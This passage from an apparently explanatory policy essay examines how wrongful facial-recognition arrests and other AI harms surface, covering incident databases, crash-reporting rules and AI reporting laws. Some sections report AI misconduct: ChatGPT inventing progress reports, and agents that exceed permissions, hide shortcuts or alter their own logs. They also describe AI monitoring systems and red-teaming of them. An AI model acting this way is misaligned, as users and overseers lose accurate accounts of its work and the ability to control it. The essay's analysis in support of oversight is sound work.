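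The fourth filter is disclosure, or whether the record reaches someone who reports it. The six unnamed New York cases seem to have stopped here, since Legal Aid's lawyers know about them but the public can't look them up. Christopher Gatlin's case went unreported for ten months after prosecutors dropped the charges.

After that, a database has to record the report. The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers, most of whom send in articles they happen to read. It usually adds cases soon after they reach the news. Its entry on Angela Lipps, *Incident 1416* (2026), dates from five days after her story appeared. Its entry on Kimberlee Williams, *Incident 1476* (2026), followed the ACLU's article by 19 days. Her case had taken almost 58 months to reach the public, so a faster database would have made almost no difference.

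Finally, the report has to cover the same kinds of cases as the database. A report limited to false matches would leave out Jason Vernau, the Miami bank customer whom the software correctly identified.

The losses compound from one filter to the next. If each of six filters let through 70 percent of the cases that reached it, about 12 percent of all cases would reach the database. If one of those filters let every case through, the share would rise only to about 17 percent.

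The cases that reach incident databases also differ from those that don't. Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to favour sudden, dramatic harm to people who speak English, have resources and are willing to talk. Lipps's entry has eight news reports, though one, about layoffs at a company in Kenya, is there by mistake. A man whom police held overnight and released would be much less likely to have an entry.

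### Arrests that surface years later

Late reports distort the trend as well as the total. The table compares the pre-2025 arrests that The Washington Post counted in January 2025, leaving out Vernau, with those that Yu and Wessler listed in April 2026.

| Year of arrest | Counted in January 2025 | Counted in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2 | 2 |
| 2020 | 1 | 1 |
| 2021 | 1 | 2 |
| 2022 | 2 | 2 |
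| 2023 | 1 | 2 |
| 2024 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 7 | 11 |

In January 2025, wrongful arrests seemed to be disappearing, with two in 2022, one in 2023 and none in 2024. Fifteen months later, the figures for the same years were two, two and two. The added cases were those of Kimberlee Williams, Jason Killinger, Robert Dillon and Javier Lorenzano-Nunez. Biometric Update's *Florida man’s facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* (2025) covered Dillon's arrest, but too late for the Post to include it.

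Alain Vizcay Osorio's arrest may be a twelfth case. ID Tech says police arrested him in 2024, but the AI Incident Database's *Wrongfully arrested individuals* page dates his case January 9, 2025. According to the page, police arrested him in Florida and he spent more than two weeks in jail. If January 9 was the day of his arrest, his case was probably not one of the pending Florence cases in the Post's article, which appeared four days later.

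The number of known wrongful arrests from before 2025 grew by 57 percent in fifteen months. At the same rate, the April 2026 list of fourteen would reach 22 by July 2027, even if police made no more wrongful arrests. That projection is based on just four cases that were reported late, and growing press interest may mean that errors now surface sooner. It also excludes arrests that nobody will report.

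### Who counts as a case

Careful counts of these arrests can differ because they use different rules for what to include. The Post counted Vernau, but the ACLU's list leaves him out because it covers only arrests that followed erroneous results. The ACLU's rule is better for judging the software, but a list meant for judging what police do with a match should include Vernau, since nobody checked the time of his transaction.

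In other cases, the facts are disputed. Detroit police wrongly arrested LaDonna Crutchfield as a shooting suspect, and her lawsuit blames facial recognition, but police dispute that it was involved. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that collects AI incidents from the news. The monitor includes her case as *Faulty AI Facial Recognition Leads to Wrongful Arrest in Detroit* (2025), but the ACLU's list does not include it.

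The AI Incident Database's *Incident 815* says that facial recognition misidentified Francisco Arteaga, the New Jersey man who pleaded guilty to robbery after four years in jail. But nobody has shown that the match was wrong. The database accepts alleged harms, so an entry does not establish that police arrested the wrong person.

The AI Incident Database also contains some wrong dates. The notes in its *Incident 896*, which covers all eight arrests in the Post's January 2025 article, put Robert Williams's arrest in 2022 and his settlement in 2023. Police arrested him in January 2020, and the settlement came in June 2024. The Post article attached to the entry also points to June 2024 for the settlement, and the database's separate entry for his arrest, *Incident 74*, dates it to January 2020.

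Incident 896 is dated January 13, 2025, the day the Post published its article. An analyst who relied on that date would put eight wrongful arrests in 2025, although the last took place in July 2024. The entries for Lipps and Kimberlee Williams use the dates of their arrests instead. Anyone who added up the entries would also count Robert Williams twice.

The OECD's monitor dates and groups incidents by news coverage. OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025) lists the Post's eight cases as a single incident in January 2025. OECD's *Facial Recognition AI Misidentifies Woman, Leading to Wrongful Six-Month Incarceration* (2026) lists Kimberlee Williams's 2021 arrest under April 2026. OECD's *Florida Man Wrongfully Arrested After Faulty AI Facial Recognition Match* (2026) lists Dillon's arrest under June 2026, when he sued.

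The monitor automatically groups articles within a moving four-day window, so it can count a story that returns to the news months later as a second incident. This may partly explain why it held 9,218 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues checked, compared with 1,460 in the AI Incident Database, where human editors review each submission.

The software that classifies entries in the AI Incident Database also labels similar cases differently. It lists the main cause as "Human" in Incident 896, which covers eight people, but as "AI" in the entries for Lipps and Kimberlee Williams. Although police trusted a match too much in all of these cases, a search for harms caused by AI would miss Incident 896.

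### An attempt to measure the trend

A rising count can mean that a technology has become more dangerous, that more people use it, or that reporters have taken more interest. Mengesha and colleagues try to separate the first two by estimating harm (*H*) and exposure (*E*), the number of occasions on which the harm could have happened, in two periods. They then compare how fast each has grown:

change in harm per exposure = (*H*₂ ÷ *H*₁) ÷ (*E*₂ ÷ *E*₁)

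A result above 1 means each use does more harm than before. If the evidence is too weak to show whether harm or exposure is rising or falling, the question counts as "unclassifiable".

For facial recognition, they asked how many people state and local police wrongfully arrest each year on facial recognition leads because of a misidentification. They said they would compare 2024 with 2025, but their harm figures are for 2022 and "the 2024 period", so the counts don't match the question. They may have changed the dates in one place and not the other.

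To measure the harm, a language model picked out matching entries in the AI Incident Database and estimated how many people each involved. It found six entries involving six people for 2022, and six entries involving 15 to 71 people for 2024. The model's judgements had been compared with those of human raters, but on questions about chatbots and driverless cars.

The jump may come largely from how the database dates its entries. Six entries can cover 15 people only if some combine several arrests. Incident 815 is probably one of these, because it describes multiple false arrests going back to 2019 but carries the date of an October 2024 Post article. Mengesha and colleagues treat database counts as a minimum, but a range that a model has estimated from combined entries is much less reliable than a list of names.

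They also used the ACLU's list and counted ten arrests in it through 2024. Yu and Wessler's article includes eleven. The person left out of the count is probably Kimberlee Williams, because her story is in the article's text but not in its bulleted list of other cases.

There is no national figure for how often police make arrests after a facial recognition search. Seven federal agencies ran about 60,000 searches up to April 2023, but state and local police, who run most of the searches, don't report theirs to any central body. Mengesha and colleagues instead used the share of US jurisdictions where police have the technology. In 2020 it was 20 percent (54 of 268 sampled cities). They extended the earlier trend to estimate 24 percent for 2022, 27 percent for 2024 and 32 percent for 2025. The 2025 figure could be as low as 25 percent or as high as 56 percent.

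The number of users is a poor measure of the number of searches. Detroit would count as one user both in 2021, when its police ran 136 searches, and in 2025, when they ran nine. A city that bans the technology but asks neighbouring cities to run searches might not count at all.

Mengesha and colleagues concluded that the trend was unclassifiable, and their own figures show why, since the two sources disagree even on its direction. Between 2022 and 2024, the database counts rose by a factor of 2.5 to 12 while the share of jurisdictions rose by a factor of about 1.1, which would make the technology at least twice as harmful per use. The ACLU's list has two arrests in each of those years, which would make it about 11 percent less harmful per use.

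One proposal is to ask experts to estimate how many cases are missed, and another is to pass a law that requires disclosure. Disclosure would help more, because experts would be guessing mostly from the cases already known.

### Crashes that companies must report

Driverless cars are easier to assess because companies have to report their crashes. Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required certain manufacturers and operators to report some crashes in which the automated driving system was on within 30 seconds of impact. These include collisions with pedestrians or other vulnerable road users, and crashes that set off an airbag, sent someone to hospital or left a vehicle needing a tow.

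Mengesha and colleagues found 537 such incidents in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, most of them involving property damage. They estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so incidents per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 even though the total number almost doubled.

The mileage is the weak part of this calculation, because the estimates come from an industry association and from milestones that Waymo, the largest operator, chose to announce. To estimate all operators' miles in 2025 from Waymo's, Mengesha and colleagues averaged two figures for Waymo's share, 49 percent of all miles and 68 percent of crash reports. The rate would still fall with either figure alone, to about 7.5 incidents per million miles in 2025 using 68 percent, or about 4.4 using 49 percent.

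The crash counts have flaws too, since two companies can report the same crash, and the crash rate doesn't show whether the cars are safer than human drivers. Still, anyone can check whether the rate is rising or falling, which nobody can do for wrongful arrests.

The rule works partly because a crash is obvious, so the company can report it without first deciding whether the software was at fault. A wrongful arrest isn't obvious in the same way.

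### What the reporting laws would catch

The European Union, California and New York have passed broader laws on reporting AI incidents. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction with an AI-specific reporting duty, though they evidently weren't counting single-industry rules such as the one on driverless cars. The EU's AI Act has two reporting duties, one for high-risk systems and one for the most powerful general-purpose models. The table sets out the laws' main terms.

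| Law | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | Publication | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days, or less for the gravest cases | None required | August 2026 as passed, with a delay proposed |
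| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The same harms | Without undue delay | None required | August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Catastrophic harm, and certain security breaches, losses of control and deceptive behaviour by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 | January 2026 |
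| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Similar to California | 72 hours | No individual reports | January 2027 |

Article 73 of the AI Act is the only reporting duty that could realistically cover a wrongful arrest. The Act treats remote biometric identification, which includes police facial recognition searches, as high-risk. Jailing an innocent person because of a false match could breach EU law protecting fundamental rights, which would make it a serious incident. A police force that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider (usually the company that makes the software) and the regulator.

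If these rules had applied to Robert Williams's arrest, the time limit for reporting could have started the next day, when two officers saw that police had the wrong man. A regulator might then have had a report by the end of January 2020, about five months before the public heard of the case. But those officers were not investigating the case, and another agency had run the search. One of the officers would have had to recognise the mistake as a reportable incident and tell someone who could report it. The Act also lets police withhold sensitive operational details.

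Kimberlee Williams's case would probably have gone unreported under Article 73, because the police didn't know who had run the search and so couldn't have told the software's maker. Vernau's case is less clear. The Act covers incidents that a system leads to "directly or indirectly", but a company could argue that its software had worked correctly.

A report under Article 73 might not help other defendants either. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't require anyone to combine the reports or share them with the public. A lawyer whose client was arrested after a search with the same software might never learn of the earlier error.

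The duty may not apply yet. The Act as passed set most high-risk rules to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as police facial recognition. Systems that public authorities were already using may have until 2030 to comply.

The other three duties would not cover any known case. Article 55 covers general-purpose models, and a program that only compares faces isn't one. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to the developers of the most powerful AI models, which don't include the usual suppliers of police face-matching software. Even if a detective had used a frontier model to compare the photographs, the harm of jailing one innocent person would be too small for either law. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion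 in damage, in a single incident.

The AI Act could also help regulators learn how often police use retrospective facial recognition. It requires police forces to send them annual reports on that use, again without sensitive operational details. If those reports include the number of searches, regulators will have a figure that no one has for the United States.

American lawmakers could use a reporting trigger like the one in the driverless car rule. Police and prosecutors would report every case in which a facial recognition search led to an arrest and the case ended without a conviction, whether or not anyone blamed the software. As with an audit of dropped cases, someone would still have to read the files, and the reports would not include innocent people who pleaded guilty. Kimberlee Williams's case would have qualified in December 2021 if the bank investigator's memo mentioning facial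 recognition counted as notice of a search.

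## How far the lessons carry over to more capable AI systems

A reporting rule for police can start from an arrest, which is hard to miss. Chatbots and AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing and running code) do a much wider range of work than face-matching software, and many of their mistakes lead to nothing as noticeable as an arrest. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue that many risks of advanced general-purpose AI may become apparent only after release, so tests beforehand can't be relied on to find them.

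### What helped the wrongful arrests surface

Four conditions helped to expose the known wrongful arrests. First, the person arrested knew the truth without relying on the software or the police. Jalil Richardson, for example, knew he had been at work in North Carolina. Second, records made without the software, such as Richardson's time sheets, could convince other people. Third, a court had to hear the challenge. Fourth, lawyers, reporters and civil liberties groups had their own reasons to investigate and publish what they found.

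Some cases surfaced without all four conditions. Christopher Gatlin had no proof of where he had been, and the case against him collapsed because a judge watched the video of the lineup. In Porcha Woodruff's case, the officer in charge saw for herself that police had the wrong woman. The four conditions are drawn only from errors that surfaced, so they don't show how many stayed hidden. But an error can easily stay hidden without these conditions, as when an innocent person has no records to show or pleads guilty.

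The table applies the conditions to three kinds of failure by more capable systems. The entries are rough judgements.

| Condition | Wrong decision about a person | Flawed work that its user accepts | Harmful conduct with no evident victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| An injured person who knows the answer | Often, if the decision depends on a fact about them | Rarely at the time | No |
| Records the system did not make | Usually, for facts | Sometimes, once somebody uses the work | Only if other software keeps them |
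| A forum that must hear a challenge | Depends on who decides | Rarely | No |
| Outsiders with a reason to investigate | Yes, if they hear of the case | Yes, if the right answer is public | Yes, but they need access |

### Wrong decisions about people

The lessons of wrongful arrests carry over most directly to other wrong decisions about individual people. Suppose an agency uses an AI system to check benefit claims, and the system wrongly flags a claimant as having a second income. The claimant isn't in jail, but she is otherwise in much the same position as Richardson. She knows the finding is false, has bank statements to prove it and can usually appeal.

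A job applicant whom a system ranks fortieth out of three hundred has much less evidence with which to challenge the result. She doesn't know how good the other applicants were, so nothing she knows contradicts the ranking. No record shows how well she would have done the job, and a private employer may not have to hear an appeal. Decisions based on predictions are especially hard to challenge. For example, a prisoner refused parole because a system rates him as dangerous can't prove it wrong by behaving well outside.

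People also complain only about errors that hurt them. Someone who is wrongly approved for a loan has no reason to report the error, just as a thief doesn't tell police that a facial recognition search missed him. A company that judged its loan system by complaints could make it look better by approving more people.

People are also more likely to challenge a failure that does them serious harm. Someone who is arrested can lose a job and a home, which is reason enough to find a lawyer or call the ACLU. A rejected job applicant usually just applies elsewhere. If a system unfairly rejects thousands of people, an outsider could find the pattern by comparing them with those it accepted, but only the employer or the software company is likely to have both sets of records.

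### Flawed work that its user accepts

People often give work to an AI system because they lack the skill or time to do it, which also makes it hard for them to judge the result. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes failures that OpenAI found by searching users' conversations with ChatGPT. One user asked for a small program to delete certain data from a spreadsheet. The request was ambiguous, and the program deleted entire rows. The user discovered the mistake after running the program and losing the data.

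Another user waited for hours because the chatbot had promised to work in the background and given delivery times. It couldn't work in the background, and it had made up its progress reports. The user became suspicious because no work arrived.

In both conversations, outside evidence contradicted the chatbot's answers, as the time sheets contradicted the case against Richardson. If a program had slightly miscalculated a column of figures, the spreadsheet would have looked normal and the user might never have noticed.

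When the right answer is public, outsiders can look for errors without waiting for someone to be harmed. Two groups did this before the US midterm elections in November 2026. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products. Researchers gave the products common Google searches about 63 close races. In an October sample, 13.9 percent of answers about how to vote contained an outdated or inaccurate fact, and 5.9 percent could have led a voter to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step.

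On voting questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated information in one out of three answers, Copilot in one out of four and ChatGPT in one out of ten. Voting questions asked in Spanish ended in a refusal, an error or no answer 32 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for the same questions in English.

The Washington Post asked six chatbots to write voter guides for addresses in every US county. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) reports that one ChatGPT guide listed a Missouri Senate race that did not exist. The chatbots often made mistakes because they cited inaccurate websites that appeared to have been written with AI. A voter who followed the link to check an answer could have found the same mistake there and taken it as confirmation.

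The testers chose the questions and could look up the answers, so they could calculate error rates, which can't be done from a list of wrongful arrests. The nonprofit may have a political interest, since its questions included attack lines aimed at Democratic candidates, but anyone can check whether a chatbot gave the right registration deadline. The error rates apply only to the questions asked, and people may ask a chatbot longer or stranger questions than they type into Google. The published results also don't identify any voter who missed a deadline because of a wrong answer.

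Such tests are also much harder to run for most of the work people give to AI. There is no published correct version of a business plan or a summary of someone's private emails to check the AI's work against, as there is for election information.

### Harmful conduct with no evident victim

An AI agent could exceed its permissions or hide a shortcut it took without harming anybody that day, so nobody would have a reason to complain or sue. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) use the term "near miss" for an event that could have caused harm but didn't. They studied incident reporting in nine industries and argue that near misses are valuable because there are so many of them. In one hospital study they cite, 82 percent of reported safety incidents caused no harm, and less than 1 percent caused major harm.

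Facial recognition has near misses too, such as when an examiner rejects a wrong candidate or a detective disproves a false match before making an arrest. Police could learn from these cases which images and galleries lead to errors, but no public collection of near misses exists.

Some AI companies look for near misses. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that monitoring internal use of a new model had revealed unwanted behaviour that the company's tests had missed, and that the company had paused access until it added safeguards. By September, OpenAI had disclosed six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour in AI models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026).

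OpenAI's disclosures show that a developer can be the first to find a failure if it watches its own system closely. No software maker seems to have been the first in the arrest cases. The disclosures are also biased in the opposite direction from a list of wrongful arrests, because they include only failures that the company caught and chose to publish.

### Self-harm in lawsuits, the press and company figures

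Since 2024, news stories have described people, often teenagers, who killed themselves after confiding in chatbots. Wrongful death lawsuits allege that the products lacked adequate safeguards. Mengesha and colleagues cite a CNN report that Google and Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, agreed to settle suits over teenagers' deaths and mental health.

In these cases, relatives had to take the injured person's place. The evidence also differed from an alibi, because a reader can often judge from the conversation itself whether a reply was dangerous, while a candidate list alone doesn't show that the top face is the wrong one. Establishing whether the replies contributed to a death is much harder than judging whether they were dangerous, and a settlement leaves that question open.

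OpenAI had data on ChatGPT conversations that families and reporters could not see. In October 2025, it reported that about 0.15 percent of its users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 850 million weekly users that December, so the same share would be nearly 1.3 million people a week.

Mengesha and colleagues combined this figure with OpenAI's test results and estimates of how many Americans use chatbots. From these, they estimated how many conversations about suicide or self-harm included a reply that encouraged it or failed to discourage it. The table compares their estimates with what they found in two incident databases.

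| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Matching entries in the OECD's monitor | 8 | 77 |
| People harmed in the OECD's entries, without duplicates and general reports | 1 | 4 |
| Estimated US conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated US conversations with an unsuitable reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |

The number of entries rose sixfold in one database and almost tenfold in the other. The estimates suggest that unsuitable replies rose by only two-thirds, and that the share of conversations containing an unsuitable reply fell from 60 percent to about 33 percent. Chatbots may therefore have become safer per conversation while giving a larger total number of dangerous replies.

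Counting people in the AI Incident Database would be even more misleading than counting entries. The language model's estimate of the number of harms, based on the entries, rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of that increase came from two general reports, one of which was OpenAI's statement about users who show signs of suicidal thoughts. A company that publishes honest figures can make its product look suddenly more dangerous, which gives its competitors a reason not to publish theirs. By May 2026, Google had not said what share of users show such signs on Gemini, the second most popular chatbot.

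The estimates also have weaknesses. The rates of unsuitable replies come from OpenAI's tests on challenging conversations, so replies in ordinary conversations were probably better. OpenAI published some of its results only as graphs or relative changes, so outsiders can't easily check them. Mengesha and colleagues had to assume that other companies' chatbots behaved like ChatGPT. They put the chance that conversations became safer on average at 59 percent and the chance that they became more dangerous at 10 percent, with the rest too uncertain to classify.

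### Why errors may be harder to find

Small errors can do a lot of harm without giving anyone a reason to investigate. If a chatbot's bad advice cost each of a million people $20, the total loss would be $20 million, but hardly anyone would hire a lawyer over $20. Many wouldn't even connect the loss with the chatbot.

Better systems can also make the remaining errors harder to see, as better face-matching software did for examiners. The same could happen with legal memos or code. A reader who would check a badly written memo may not check a fluent one that contains a single false citation, especially if the last fifty memos were correct.

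An AI agent may also write the account of its own work that its user reads. Several people together lost the details of the match to Kimberlee Williams, but a single agent could do a whole task and then leave the crucial step out of its summary. ChatGPT's invented progress reports are a simple example of a false account.

A log of an agent's commands and file changes, kept by other software, is much better evidence than the agent's own summary. But it may run to thousands of lines, and a user who wanted to save time is unlikely to read them. An agent with enough access might also be able to alter the log, so users need to store the log where the agent can't reach it.

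### Why errors may be easier to find

A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can keep a record of every conversation. Police facial recognition searches leave much less complete records, as Kimberlee Williams's case showed.

The company can also have software read its records. OpenAI used models, which Sheahan calls AI judges, to find conversations where the user's mood got worse and assess whether ChatGPT might have caused this. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to break OpenAI's published rules for its models. More capable judges were better at finding real problems without raising false alarms, so the method may improve as AI does.

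But this kind of search starts with an unhappy user, so the judges would miss a wrong tax calculation that the user was delighted with. Sheahan reports that the judges found some problems that users apparently hadn't noticed, but a fall in the user's mood had led them to those conversations. They were partly lucky to find one case, in which ChatGPT had polished a message that may have been part of a romance scam. They flagged it because the user writing the message seemed distressed, and the conversation could not show how the person receiving it felt.

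The search also covers only users whose settings let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. If people run a freely available model on their own computers, its developer may have no record of their conversations.

Large logs also pose the same problem as large galleries. Suppose 100 out of 10 million answers have a serious flaw, and an automatic reviewer catches 60 of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 sound answers. It would raise about 10,060 alarms, and fewer than 1 percent would be genuine. A slower second reviewer might keep 54 of the 60 genuine alarms and dismiss 99 percent of the false ones. That would leave about 154 alarms, roughly a third of them genuine, and people could reasonably check them all. These numbers are invented, but they show why a developer would want several stages of review.

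OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a layered system for monitoring the company's internal use of its models. Probes of a model's internal activity are followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent and a further automated investigation, and people respond to the findings. The aim is to step in before an incident gets worse, which no one managed to do in the known arrest cases. Rein and Kaufman (2026) report in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that outside testers found gaps in the system as it stood in July.

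Adding layers of review helps less if they share a weakness, as the two witnesses who picked out Richardson did. A reviewing model trained on much the same data as the model it checks may fail to flag the same false claim. Checking the claim against something outside both models, such as a bank record or the result of running the finished program, is more useful than a review by another similar model.

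Once a company finds a fault in its model, it can correct the model for all users at once, whereas British police kept using an outdated version of their search software. But correcting a model doesn't repair the work it has already done, just as Detroit's stricter rules didn't cancel the old warrant for Robert Williams. A company that fixes a serious fault should therefore search its logs for earlier answers with the same fault and tell the people who received them.

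Updating every copy at once can also spread a new fault to everyone on the same day, and users who compare answers will find that the answers all match.

### Which measures the arrests support

The arrest cases most strongly support telling people when AI played a part in a decision about them. Kimberlee Williams learned of the facial recognition search too late to sue for malicious prosecution, and most of the defendants The Washington Post reached didn't know that a search had been used in their cases. Gatlin's long case showed that notice alone is not enough. People also need to know what the system concluded, what information it used and where to challenge the result. Someone whose claim was rejected would learn very little from a general statement that an organisation uses AI.

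Organisations can disclose these details only if they have kept them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) includes a template report form with fields for the name and version of the AI system and how people were using it. The detectives in Kimberlee Williams's case could not have filled it in. Telling people that AI was used would also do little about flawed work, because users usually already know, although the people they pass the work on to may not. If harmful conduct has no evident victim, there is nobody to notify.

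The arrests also support keeping logs that people can link to outcomes, but mainly because they show how little auditors can learn without such logs. Reporters in Miami did link logs to outcomes, but nobody has published a review of the cases they identified, so we don't know how many errors a review would find.

For general-purpose AI, the outcome is often in someone else's records, such as a hospital's or an employer's. Linking every conversation to what later happened to the user would also seriously invade the user's privacy. It makes more sense to require linked records for consequential decisions about people, where the organisation that acts on the output normally keeps a file already.

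The case for sampling work that users have accepted rests more on analogy. None of the known arrests came to light because somebody checked a random sample of apparently successful searches, but only such a check is likely to find an innocent person who pleaded guilty. The election tests show that checking answers nobody has complained about can uncover many errors, at least when the correct answers are public.

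The rarer a flaw is, the less likely random sampling is to find it. If one accepted answer in 200 has a serious flaw, experts who check 500 at random have about a 92 percent chance of finding at least one. If they recognise only half of the flaws they see, the chance falls to 71 percent. If only one answer in 100,000 has a flaw, the chance is about 0.5 percent even if they recognise every flaw. Rare and dangerous behaviour therefore calls for a targeted search.

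Aviation provides strong evidence for protected reporting channels, but the arrest cases provide very little. Pilots and other aviation workers can report safety problems to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, and the regulator generally can't use these reports to punish anyone. Wei and Heim write that the system has received more than two million reports since 1975. But a similar programme for American railways attracted only 23 of about 800 companies.

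AI companies could turn out to be more like the railways. Wei and Heim point to strong competition among the companies and their reluctance to share technical data. They also note that labour unions, which help run some of the aviation programmes, are almost absent from the AI industry. Even so, people inside an organisation sometimes know about an error early, as the officer in Woodruff's case did. A direct channel to someone who could drop the case might have saved much of the nineteen days that followed.

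Wei and Heim also warn against using one reporting system both to learn from mistakes and to punish them, because fear of punishment discourages reports. An AI regulator would therefore need a separate system for holding people accountable for serious harm.

A reporting system can also find problems that regulators didn't think to specify beforehand, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts among the main benefits of such a system. But regulators can't rely on the public to report problems to them directly. Wei and Heim cite a European survey in which 81 percent of consumers with a product problem had told the retailer or service provider, 26 percent the manufacturer and only 10 percent a government agency. If AI users behave similarly, most complaints will go to the company whose chatbot or app they use, and a regulator will see them only if that company has to pass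 them on.

The evidence for outside audits is mixed. Accounts of the New York inspectors' report give no count of wrongful arrests. Legal Aid's lawyers, who had a client with evidence of his innocence, found a search that an audit of the main unit's log would have missed. An auditor who sees only the organisation's own monitoring records will probably miss what the monitoring missed, so auditors should also get complaints and cases from outside.

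The White House has made audits central to its dealings with AI companies. In September 2026, six companies signed a four-point plan focused on independent audits and internal controls. The plan leaves the industry to regulate itself, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports January dates for control standards and board reviews. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that the accord is nonbinding.

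Companies that hire their own auditors can choose lenient ones or limit what the auditors see. A public body could check the auditors' work, but the obvious candidate, the Commerce Department's AI safety centre, may not be independent enough. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

The audits could still be useful if auditors look for failures as well as controls. They could plant known errors in a company's logs and count how many its monitoring catches, or take complaints that users made elsewhere and check whether the company had already found those problems.
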